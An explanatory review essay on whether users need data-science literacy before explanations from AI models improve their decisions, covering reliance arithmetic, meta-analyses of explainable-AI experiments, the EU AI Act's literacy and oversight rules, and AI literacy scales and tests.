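# Do users need data-science literacy before AI explanations improve their decisions?

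## Explanations in decisions made by people and AI together

In many fields, people now make decisions after seeing the output of a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past cases to predict something about a new one. Before ruling on bail, judges consult a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and some American counties give child-welfare workers a risk model to help them choose which reports of abuse to investigate. In *Explain to Decide*, a review of research on such decisions, Rogha (2023) gives two reasons for keeping a person involved: models make mistakes that can have very serious consequences, and ethics or law may require a human to decide. A decision that a person makes after seeing a model's advice is called a joint decision, or hybrid human-AI decision.

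Many of these systems also show an explanation, which is information meant to tell the user why the model gave its output. Designers hope that explanations will help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but experiments have mostly not found this effect. One proposed reason is that users lack data-science literacy, the ability to reason about data, probability and trained models well enough to interpret an output and its explanation.

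### The main kinds of explanation

In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor has to decide whether a patient with a cough and a fever has pneumonia. A model processes the patient's chest X-ray and medical record and outputs "pneumonia, 81% probable". The doctor may agree or disagree, and is responsible for the decision either way. The system may show only this prediction, or it may add an explanation, which can take several forms.

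A feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for how much it moved the prediction. It might show that this patient's temperature raised the predicted probability of pneumonia by 14 percentage points and the oxygen level raised it by 9, while a normal breathing rate lowered it by 5. SHAP and LIME are common methods for producing such numbers. A saliency map is a similar explanation for images, with a coloured overlay marking the regions of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

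The system might instead show similar cases, such as three earlier patients who turned out to have pneumonia. Or it might offer a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For example, the model would have predicted no pneumonia if the temperature had been 37.2 degrees instead of 38.9. Finally, the explanation can be written in ordinary sentences. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, propose using large language models for this, so that a clinician and an engineer would each get an explanation suited to what they know.

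Each form of explanation requires something different from its reader. Many explanations may also be incomplete or even misleading about what the model did, because developers compute them after the fact as simplified approximations of a model too complex to inspect directly.

### Reliance and joint accuracy

The doctor can over-rely on the model by accepting its advice when the advice is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

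When a task has only two options, a short formula connects these habits to results. Write *p* for the model's accuracy, *a* for the share of right advice that the doctor accepts and *b* for the share of wrong advice that the doctor accepts. The doctor reaches the right answer by accepting right advice, which happens in a fraction *p·a* of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Rejecting wrong advice is enough, because only the correct option then remains. Therefore:

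joint accuracy = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose the model is right for 80% of patients (*p* = 0.80), so among 1,000 patients it gives correct advice on 800 and wrong advice on 200. The table covers three invented situations.

| What the doctor sees | *a* | *b* | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 720 | 60 | 0.780 |
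| Prediction with a merely persuasive explanation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 760 | 30 | 0.790 |
| Prediction with an explanation the doctor reads well | 0.93 | 0.45 | 744 | 110 | 0.854 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. The gap between *a* and *b*, which measures how well the doctor tells good advice from bad, halves from 0.20 to 0.10. Accuracy still rises by one point because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. The doctor gains 40 correct decisions by accepting more right advice and loses 30 by accepting more wrong advice. A small rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that anyone understood the explanation. The rise also depends on how often the model is right. If it is right only 60% of the time, the same acceptance rates give an accuracy of 0.66 without the explanation and 0.63 with it.

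A doctor who accepted all advice would score 0.80, the model's accuracy. To do better, the doctor has to reject wrong advice in more cases than right advice. Given only the prediction, the doctor rejects wrong advice 60 times and right advice 80 times, so accepting all the advice would have been better. A doctor who also reads the explanation well rejects wrong advice 110 times and right advice 56 times, and so scores above 0.80.

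Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. If the unaided doctor gets 75% of cases right, only the last row of the table qualifies, although the other two rows also improve on the doctor's unaided accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that found both patterns, using a model with 73% accuracy on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the model, which is worse than the model alone. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

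The formula treats a missed pneumonia and a needless course of antibiotics as equally bad, although hospitals would not. It also counts a case as "acceptance" whenever the doctor would have reached the same answer without the advice. To avoid the second problem, some experimenters ask for a judgement before showing the advice and count only changes of mind.

### What explanations add on average

To test whether an explanation helps, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) included such a group. They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each classify 50 descriptions of individuals. Half the participants judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, and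 the other half judged whether a person had a high or low income. Within each half, a third received no AI help, a third saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule naming the few features that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the values of the others. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

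On the income task, people who saw predictions, with or without explanations, were more accurate than people without help. The difference between the two groups who saw predictions was not statistically significant (p-value = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the model was right about 69% of the time and unaided people about 64%, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations had no significant effect on their ability to do this. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 14 scored higher than the model on their set of cases, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

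Without the prediction-only group, the income results would have seemed to show that explanations helped. But Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. Earlier results were also mixed. In the version published in 2021, Alufaisan and colleagues list two studies in which adding explanations worked better than showing the prediction alone, one about the fat content of pictured meals and one about deceptive hotel reviews. They also list a study of reoffending and loan risks that found no added benefit, and two others, on property values and incomes, that found some evidence of harm.

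Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many experiments, is the usual way to resolve such disagreement. The results below are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence…* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt and covered nine articles. It found that explanations had a small added effect over predictions alone, but the effect was not statistically significant.

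Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second gap did not differ significantly between conditions with explanations (*g* = −0.25) and conditions without them (*g* = −0.21). This comparison is fairly loose because the experiments with explanations also differed from the others in task, model and participants.

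Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks and all with separate groups of participants for each condition. Compared with no help, a prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,600 participants). Compared with the prediction alone, it improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants), so most of the benefit came from the prediction. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations there would be about one percentage point.

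Even this small gain may be overstated. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they left participants out of the analysis. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in the studies at high risk and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The form of the explanation also made little difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

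Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that classify or predict. The newest synthesis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier syntheses, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI, by 0.35. In this synthesis, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). This is the most favourable result for explanations in any of these syntheses, but it does not isolate their effect, because the baseline is a person without AI, as in Haag's figure of 0.52, and systems that give explanations may differ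 from the rest in other ways. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

An average close to zero can hide large benefits under particular conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants ever learned the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they performed better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Feedback may let people learn what an explanation looks like when the model is wrong. However, none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the difference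 is only a correlation. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback after every case and found no significant benefit from the explanation.

Researchers disagree about why explanations add so little. Explanations may persuade as well as inform, as in the middle row of the table above. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Everyone received a model's advice, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The explanations made the model seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right first answer to wrong advice. But it was also associated with more trust in the model's competence and a stronger sense that the model was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more such switches. The experimenters varied only the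 explanation and measured the attitudes by questionnaire, so the links between attitudes and behaviour are less certain than the explanation's effect on perceived transparency.

Other researchers blame the explanations, which may be too complex or misleading, or the users, who may lack the motivation or knowledge to work with them. Paterakis and colleagues describe how the knowledge problem arises in practice. Engineers, who can easily read plots of feature importance, give them to clinicians or energy traders, believing that this makes the model transparent. The clinicians and traders know their own subject well but are often not very familiar with the statistical assumptions behind the plots, and they want answers to different questions, such as what would happen if they intervened.

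If that account is right, the average mixes users who can understand an explanation with users who cannot, and the benefit should appear once researchers separate the two groups. The existing meta-analyses cannot separate them. Haag had to leave out factors including AI literacy, the wider set of skills for recognising, using and judging AI systems, because most studies did not report the relevant measures or varied too little to allow a comparison.

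## What it means to call literacy a precondition

The claim that users need data-science literacy before explanations help them can be read in several ways, and a result that refutes one reading may not refute another. When researchers compare users who have this literacy with users who don't, the pattern to look for depends on which reading they are testing.

### Necessary, sufficient or a moderator

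On the strictest reading, literacy is necessary for explanations to improve decisions. This would be false if a group with little data-science knowledge made better decisions with an explanation than with the prediction alone. The group would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong, because an explanation can also raise accuracy merely by persuading people, which requires no literacy, as it did for the doctor in the earlier example.

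Another reading is that literacy is sufficient, meaning that once users have it, explanations improve their decisions. This would be false if literate users gained nothing from an explanation that contained useful information. The claim is strong, since even a statistician may not look at the explanation when in a hurry.

On the most modest reading, literacy is a moderator, a variable that changes the size of another variable's effect. Explanations would help more as literacy rises, but people with little literacy might still benefit somewhat. An equal gain at every level of literacy would refute this reading. To show that, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference in gain that would matter in practice. A statistically nonsignificant difference is not enough, because the study may have been too small to detect a real one.

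If explanations helped nobody, literacy would be a precondition only in an empty sense, because there would be no benefit that depended on it. If literacy is necessary and only literate users gain, the average benefit across all users equals the literate share multiplied by literate users' average gain. The average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis was 0.09 standard deviations, so if half the participants were literate, their average gain would have to be 0.18. If only a tenth were literate, it would have to be 0.9, large enough that even small experiments with literate users should detect it.

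### The argument in five premises

The case for the claim has five premises. The table pairs each with a kind of study that can test it.

| Premise | Study that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The explanation carries information about whether the prediction is right. | Computer analysis, without participants, comparing explanations of right and wrong predictions | The explanations look alike in both cases |
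| 2. Extracting that information takes data-science knowledge. | Comprehension test for people with and without the knowledge | Both groups do equally well |
| 3. Many users lack that knowledge. | Knowledge test for a representative sample of real users | Most users pass |
| 4. Users who extract the information act on it. | Experiment recording both what people understood and whether they took the advice | People notice a warning sign and accept the advice anyway |
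| 5. Acting on it raises accuracy. | Comparison of final decisions with the correct answers | Overruling the model loses as many right answers as it gains |

All five are factual, but two depend on more than observation. How much data-science knowledge an explanation requires depends partly on what counts as data-science knowledge. If reading a bar chart counts, almost every explanation requires some. Whether acting on the information raises accuracy depends partly on arithmetic.

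Suppose that in 80 of the pneumonia model's 800 right predictions and 80 of its 200 wrong ones, the saliency map shows that the model relied on a label printed in the corner of the X-ray. When the map highlights the label, the model is right only half the time. In the other 840 cases, it is right 720 times, or 86% of the time. The map therefore provides information about whether a prediction is right.

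When the map highlights the label, as it does in 160 cases, the doctor can set the model's answer aside and diagnose the patient unaided. The model is right in 80 of those cases. If the doctor is right in 75% of them, that yields 120 correct answers instead of 80, and joint accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The benefit therefore depends on the doctor's medical skill as well as on the explanation. Simply reversing the model's answer in those cases would leave accuracy at 0.80, because the doctor would gain 80 right answers and lose 80.

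The same case shows why the premise about data-science knowledge is disputable. Someone trained in machine learning would recognise a familiar fault, in which a model has learned to identify the scanner or the ward instead of the disease. But a doctor without that training might also distrust the prediction, because a printed label is not a symptom. If domain knowledge is enough to extract the information, data-science literacy is unnecessary, at least for this kind of error.

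The five premises support the claim that data-science literacy is necessary more directly than the claim that it is sufficient. Even if users need data-science knowledge to extract the information, some who have that knowledge may not extract it. The sufficiency claim also depends on literate users looking at explanations and reading them correctly.

Matschak and colleagues question whether understanding an explanation leads to better decisions. They argue that earlier researchers who blamed the failure of explanations on users' motivation or AI literacy implicitly assumed that an explanation works as intended once people engage with it. They propose that explanations can have side effects, namely extra trust and a shift of responsibility to the model, even in people who process them as the designers hoped. In their used-car experiment, the side effects associated with more switches to wrong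 advice had no comparable effect on switches from a wrong first answer to right advice. If this is correct, some literate users could understand an explanation and still rely on the model too much. The experiment does not show that directly, because it measured how transparent the model seemed to people, not whether they understood it correctly.

### Testing for an interaction

Separate studies of the premises can locate a weak link, but a single experiment can test the claim as a whole. It has four groups, in what researchers call a 2 × 2 design. Half of the literate users see predictions only and half see predictions with explanations, and the experimenters divide the other users in the same way. The measure of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between two gains:

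interaction = (literate users' accuracy with explanations − their accuracy without) − (other users' accuracy with explanations − their accuracy without)

The table gives four invented results, in percentages of correct decisions.

| Invented result | Other users, without → with explanation | Literate users, without → with explanation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literate users are simply more accurate | 70 → 72 (+2) | 78 → 80 (+2) | 0 |
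| Only literate users benefit | 70 → 70 (0) | 72 → 78 (+6) | +6 |
| Everyone benefits, literate users more | 70 → 73 (+3) | 72 → 79 (+7) | +4 |
| Explanations mislead the other users | 70 → 66 (−4) | 72 → 72 (0) | +4 |

In the top row, literate users with explanations beat other users with explanations by eight points. Literate users were also eight points ahead without explanations, perhaps because they are better at the task or reason more carefully, and the explanation added two points for both groups. If a study gave everyone an explanation, researchers would find the eight-point gap and might credit it to literacy, because they would have no groups without explanations for comparison.

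The two bottom rows have the same interaction but opposite practical implications. In one, explanations are worth showing to everybody, while in the other they help nobody and literacy only protects people from harm. A positive interaction is therefore evidence that literacy moderates the effect of explanations, but judging whether literacy is necessary or sufficient requires looking at each group's own gain.

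Which group benefits more can also depend on the scale. Suppose other users improve from 60% to 70% accuracy and literate users from 90% to 95%. The other users gained twice as many percentage points, but they eliminated only a quarter of their errors, while the literate users eliminated half. Researchers who choose the scale after seeing such results could conclude that either group benefited more.

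Interactions are also hard to detect. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of *σ* between individuals, the standard error of the interaction is 2*σ*/√*n*. With 50 people per group and the 11-point standard deviation of the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the 95% confidence interval would extend about six points either way, so a study of that size would usually miss a true interaction of four points. Researchers would need roughly 240 people per group, or 950 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 3,800 in all for the same chance of detecting an interaction of two points.

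### Measured literacy and assigned training

Experimenters can randomly assign who sees an explanation, but participants arrive with whatever literacy they have. The simplest approach is to test everyone and group them by score. But people who score well also tend to differ in other ways, such as education, comfort with numbers or willingness to concentrate.

Suppose that only carefulness matters. Explanations raise careful people's accuracy by six points and don't change hasty people's accuracy, whatever they know about data. Of 100 users who pass the literacy test, 75 are careful, and of 100 who fail, 25 are. Explanations then raise accuracy by 4.5 points on average among those who pass and by 1.5 points among those who fail. This three-point difference is an interaction between literacy and explanations, even though literacy itself has no effect. Researchers can adjust for carefulness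 if they have measured it, but not for traits they didn't think to measure.

Suppose the researchers instead ignore the test and choose 100 of the same 200 people at random for a course in data science. About 50 careful people end up in each half. Both halves gain three points from explanations, so the interaction is correctly zero. Randomly assigned training is therefore stronger evidence than measured literacy. At least one published experiment, on identifying mushrooms, has crossed training with explanations in this way.

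Assigned training also has weaknesses. A course may make people more cautious or more motivated without teaching them much, so the comparison group should spend the same time on an unrelated lesson. Researchers also need to test whether the course raised literacy. Even if an hour of teaching makes no difference to decisions, a degree in statistics might still help. Studies that measure existing literacy cover a much wider range, from people who have never seen a probability plot to professional data scientists. The claim would be best supported if both kinds of study found the same interaction.

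### Calls for training and the EU AI Act

People who advise organisations often assume some version of the claim. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, recommends training all end users to recognise when an explanation may be misleading and when to seek further verification. Its example is a bank that gives its loan officers an AI risk assessment with the main risk factors highlighted. The bank would have to add a step to its procedure in which officers interpret the explanation and decide whether to follow, modify or override the recommendation, and train them to do this.

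The same white paper also calls for explanations that end users can understand without technical knowledge of machine learning. This is in some tension with its first recommendation, because such explanations would reduce the need for it. The two are compatible if an explanation can be easy to read and still hard to evaluate. Ramachandram and colleagues want users to judge faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation represents the model, and users can't tell whether a sentence or chart is faithful from how clear it is. On that view, users need to be able to judge faithfulness, which is a narrower skill than general data-science literacy.

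European Union law also addresses AI literacy. Article 4 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. The original article, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025.

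In July 2026 the EU weakened its AI literacy requirement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The original wording resembled a precondition because it required staff to reach a sufficient level, whereas the new wording fits the more modest idea that more literacy is better. The reasons given in the preamble are that a strict obligation would not suit every organisation and that it burdened smaller companies in particular, so evidence about decisions does not seem to have driven the change.

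Official guidance leaves the content of the training largely open. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, requires no standard course or certificate in its *AI literacy*. It recommends starting with the basics of data and AI, then moving on to technical aspects of the systems in use and to training for particular roles. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment, says that people with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as literate without further action, depending on the tool and their qualification. Employers should still check that such staff know the organisation's own systems and their risks, but have no duty to measure what their staff know.

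Two further articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and they bear more directly on explanations. Article 14 concerns design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" as an aid to interpretation. In terms of the five premises, it covers both extracting the information and acting on it.

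The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. This is the Act's clearest use of training as a precondition, but it applies to overseeing the system whether or not the system shows explanations. Neither article specifies data-science knowledge, so a deployer could argue that medical expertise and practice with the particular model are enough.

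The 2026 amendment delayed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for certain products where other EU law provides at least equivalent protection.

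A hospital in the EU that uses the pneumonia model therefore already has to support its doctors' AI literacy. If the model is a high-risk medical device, the hospital must also assign competent, trained people to oversee it from August 2028. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

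## What data-science literacy is and how it is measured

To compare literate users with other users, researchers must define data-science literacy and measure it in each participant. Data-science literacy overlaps with several other kinds of knowledge, and most existing questionnaires and tests measure AI literacy, which is broader.

### Related kinds of knowledge

Suppose the pneumonia model from the earlier example shows a bar chart of its SHAP values next to the prediction of 81%. Several kinds of knowledge could help the doctor.

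| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | What it lets the doctor do |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | Numbers, percentages and simple probabilities | See that 81% means about four patients in five |
| Statistical literacy | Understanding and judging statistical results | Ask how common pneumonia was in the model's test data |
| Chart reading | Getting information out of graphs | See from the bars that temperature raised the prediction most |
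| Knowledge of machine learning | How models learn from data and how they fail | Suspect that the model recognises the scanner instead of the disease |
| AI literacy | Recognising, using and judging AI systems in general | Notice that the software uses AI and consider whether it treats patients fairly |
| Domain knowledge | The subject of the decision | Know which other illnesses cause a cough and a fever |

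Data-science literacy is the numeracy, statistical literacy, chart reading and knowledge of machine learning that a user needs to interpret a model's output and its explanation. Someone can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another, so a single score may hide a weakness in the skill that matters.

In *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues define statistical literacy as the knowledge people need to understand and critically evaluate statistical results when making decisions. They argue that people don't need to know every technical detail of an algorithm, but should understand that it uses statistical methods to classify, sort and rank information. In their experiment with 1,921 people from 20 countries, those with more statistical literacy trusted algorithms less in high-stakes situations but more in low-stakes situations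 with familiar algorithms. The experiment measured trust in described scenarios, so it doesn't show whether statistically literate people were better at telling good advice from bad.

The common definition of AI literacy, from a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, is a set of competencies for critically evaluating AI, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool online, at home and at work. *Designing Co-Creative, Embodied AI Literacy Interventions for Informal Learning Spaces* (Long, 2021) uses this definition to design museum exhibits for people who may have no interest in programming AI. The framework groups 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people perceive it and how people should use it. Some competencies, such as knowing the steps of machine learning and interpreting data critically, belong to data-science literacy,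 while others, such as recognising AI and thinking about its ethics, do not. Reading an explanation isn't one of the 17. The framework includes explainability only as a design principle, something for the designers of AI learning activities to provide.

### Three hard cases

Data-science literacy requires the ability to reason about trained models, which people can have without building one. There is some evidence that the two abilities are separate. In *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023), 300 German-speaking adults rated their own AI skills. Ratings of the ability to create AI did not belong to the same underlying factor as the other AI literacy ratings, and correlated with that factor at only 0.49. A radiologist who reads probabilities well but has never trained a model still needs to know that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for example by recognising a label on the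 X-ray. A radiologist who knows this is literate in the relevant sense. If a study counted only people with coding experience as literate, any benefit this radiologist got from explanations would look like evidence that literacy is unnecessary.

A programmer may have the opposite problem. Suppose a programmer builds a model that flags 90% of fraudulent insurance claims and 5% of honest ones, and one claim in 100 is fraudulent. When a manager asks how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent, the programmer says 90%. But among 10,000 claims, the model flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or about 15%, are fraudulent. The programmer knows machine learning but ignores the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Studies that measure literacy by job title or a computer science degree would wrongly count this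 programmer as literate.

A clerk who has spent years with a program that reads handwritten forms, and has learned that it often mistakes a 7 for a 1, may rely on it more appropriately than a data scientist would. But much of this knowledge of one model would become useless if the office bought different software, whereas data-science literacy would carry over. An experiment can separate the two by giving people a model they have never used. If the clerk does well only with the familiar program, that supports the rival view that knowledge of the particular model matters more.

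### Self-rating scales

On a self-rating scale, people rate how far statements about their abilities apply to them. One example is SNAIL, the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". *Medical students’ AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* describes how SNAIL's developers wrote a set of statements, had experts judge their relevance and then collected self-ratings from a large sample of non-experts. A statistical analysis of the answers produced subscales for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale has 31 items and that 53 experts helped check its content.

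MAILS, the Meta AI Literacy Scale by Carolus and colleagues, has 34 items, each rated from 0 to 10. Eighteen cover AI literacy, including "I know definitions of artificial intelligence" and "I can tell if I am dealing with an application based on artificial intelligence." Four are about creating AI. The other 12 are about confidence and self-control, such as solving problems with AI or managing frustration while using it. One of these, "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions", is close to avoiding over-reliance, but a person who rejected all AI advice, good or bad, could truthfully rate it 10. None of the 34 items mentions explanations.

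Carolus and colleagues chose self-ratings because these should help predict who will use AI. In the psychological theory they draw on, people's belief in their own ability strongly influences whether they intend to do something. But the debate about explanations concerns how well people use AI, and confidence may be a poor guide to that. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* found strong evidence that the items of MAILS fit together statistically, but noted that nobody had validated their content with the people the scale is meant for.

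Most research still measures literacy with self-ratings. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, a review of studies on the kind of users who would work with the pneumonia model, found that most studies used self-ratings and few used performance tests.

### Objective tests

An objective test counts right answers. One of the best known is by Marie Hornberger and colleagues, who based its questions on Long and Magerko's competencies. The original questions include "What can weak AI NOT do?", where "weak" AI means AI for particular tasks, and "What legal challenges do AI applications entail?" Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, updated the test after the release of ChatGPT and gave it to 1,465 students in Germany, Britain and the United States. The updated version had 29 multiple-choice questions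 and one task where students ordered the steps of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

A later 28-question version covers 14 of the 17 competencies. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues list its items in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*. Thirteen are about how AI works, including the difference between training and test data and whether data are representative. The items closest to explanations are one on visualising data and one on "black boxes", models whose inner workings people can't readily follow. None is about interpreting a feature attribution, a saliency map or a counterfactual explanation, so someone could score highly without ever having seen one.

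Newer tests have similar limits. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews them, including GLAT, which tests knowledge of generative AI, and AICOS, a broader test for adults. GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks using generative AI better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did. This is evidence that a test can measure more than vocabulary, although the tasks did not involve the kinds of explanation discussed here. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT questions, such as those on how a model splits text into pieces, may test only whether a teacher knows the technical terms.

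| Instrument | Type | Content | Does it test reading explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 31 self-ratings | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application | No, it collects only self-ratings |
| MAILS | 34 self-ratings | Using, understanding, detecting and creating AI, ethics, confidence, self-control | No, and no item mentions explanations |
| Hornberger test | 28 to 30 questions | AI concepts, machine learning, data, ethics | No item on interpreting one |
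| GLAT | 20 questions | Knowing, using, evaluating and creating with generative AI, ethics | Not one of its four areas |
| AICOS | 51 questions | Applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, generative AI, ethics | Not one of its six areas |

Researchers could instead show people an explanation and ask what it means. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 23 data scientists explored a dataset with SHAP and then answered ten questions about the data and the model. Such questions measure objective understanding of an explanation. But if a study used them to decide who is literate, literate users would understand explanations better by definition, and the study couldn't test whether reading an explanation takes data-science knowledge. Researchers need to test general data-science knowledge before people see any explanation, and use a separate test for how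 well they understand the explanation.

### Do self-ratings match test scores?

In *Meta AI literacy scale*, Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) compared MAILS with other questionnaires and with the Hornberger test. Among 149 English-speaking adults, the MAILS AI literacy score correlated at 0.85 with the total score on another self-rating scale. Among 120 German adults, it correlated at only 0.21 with scores on the Hornberger test, so self-ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in test scores. People's ratings of their ability to create AI were almost unrelated to their test scores (0.02). Ratings of how well they controlled their emotions while using AI had the strongest correlation with test scores (0.41), which Koch and colleagues had not expected.

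Imprecise measurement explains little of the low correlation (0.21) between the Hornberger test and MAILS. If the test is about as reliable as in its later student sample (0.74) and MAILS has a reliability of 0.90, correcting for both would raise the correlation only to about 0.26. A difference in content probably matters more, since MAILS includes everyday use of AI while the test is mainly about concepts. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.25, for the MAILS items on knowing and understanding AI.

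Verí pooled this result with two from the developers of AICOS and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies come from one research programme and use some form of MAILS. The largest carries about three-quarters of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value don't match. The estimate is therefore shaky, but it doesn't support using self-ratings in place of a test. By contrast, AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with another objective test.

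To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues wrote self-rating items and test questions for the same framework and gave both to 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. One self-rating item was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." In one test question, teachers chose which of four classroom tasks based on a video game called for a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs. Correlations between self-rated and tested areas were still weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24.

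Zhang and colleagues identified 43 teachers who rated themselves high compared with their test scores and 59 with the opposite pattern. Teachers were classified relative to one another, so the grouping doesn't show that the 43 claimed knowledge they lacked. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about the role of earlier AI courses. In their results, they report overestimation only among teachers who had learned about AI before, but in their discussion they call it milder in that group than among the rest.

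Self-ratings can also reverse a comparison between groups. In the multinational study, German students scored higher than American students on the test, while American students expressed more confidence in their AI knowledge and skills.

### What happened when Naqvi and colleagues recruited experts

Naqvi and colleagues wanted to compare novice and expert data scientists, so they needed to know how much each volunteer knew. They first advertised on LinkedIn and in machine-learning forums on Reddit, and included both MAILS and the Hornberger test in the sign-up survey. They dropped MAILS because almost everyone rated themselves highly on it, so it could not distinguish experts from novices.

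The objective test also failed. The researchers received 400 responses with high scores, but most of those they interviewed from this group knew much less about AI and machine learning than their scores indicated. These participants were also using generative AI during the study. They may have used it on the sign-up test too, although the researchers don't say they established this. People take the test online and unsupervised, and a chatbot can answer multiple-choice questions about basic AI concepts. The study also paid participants $40, which gave people a reason to appear qualified.

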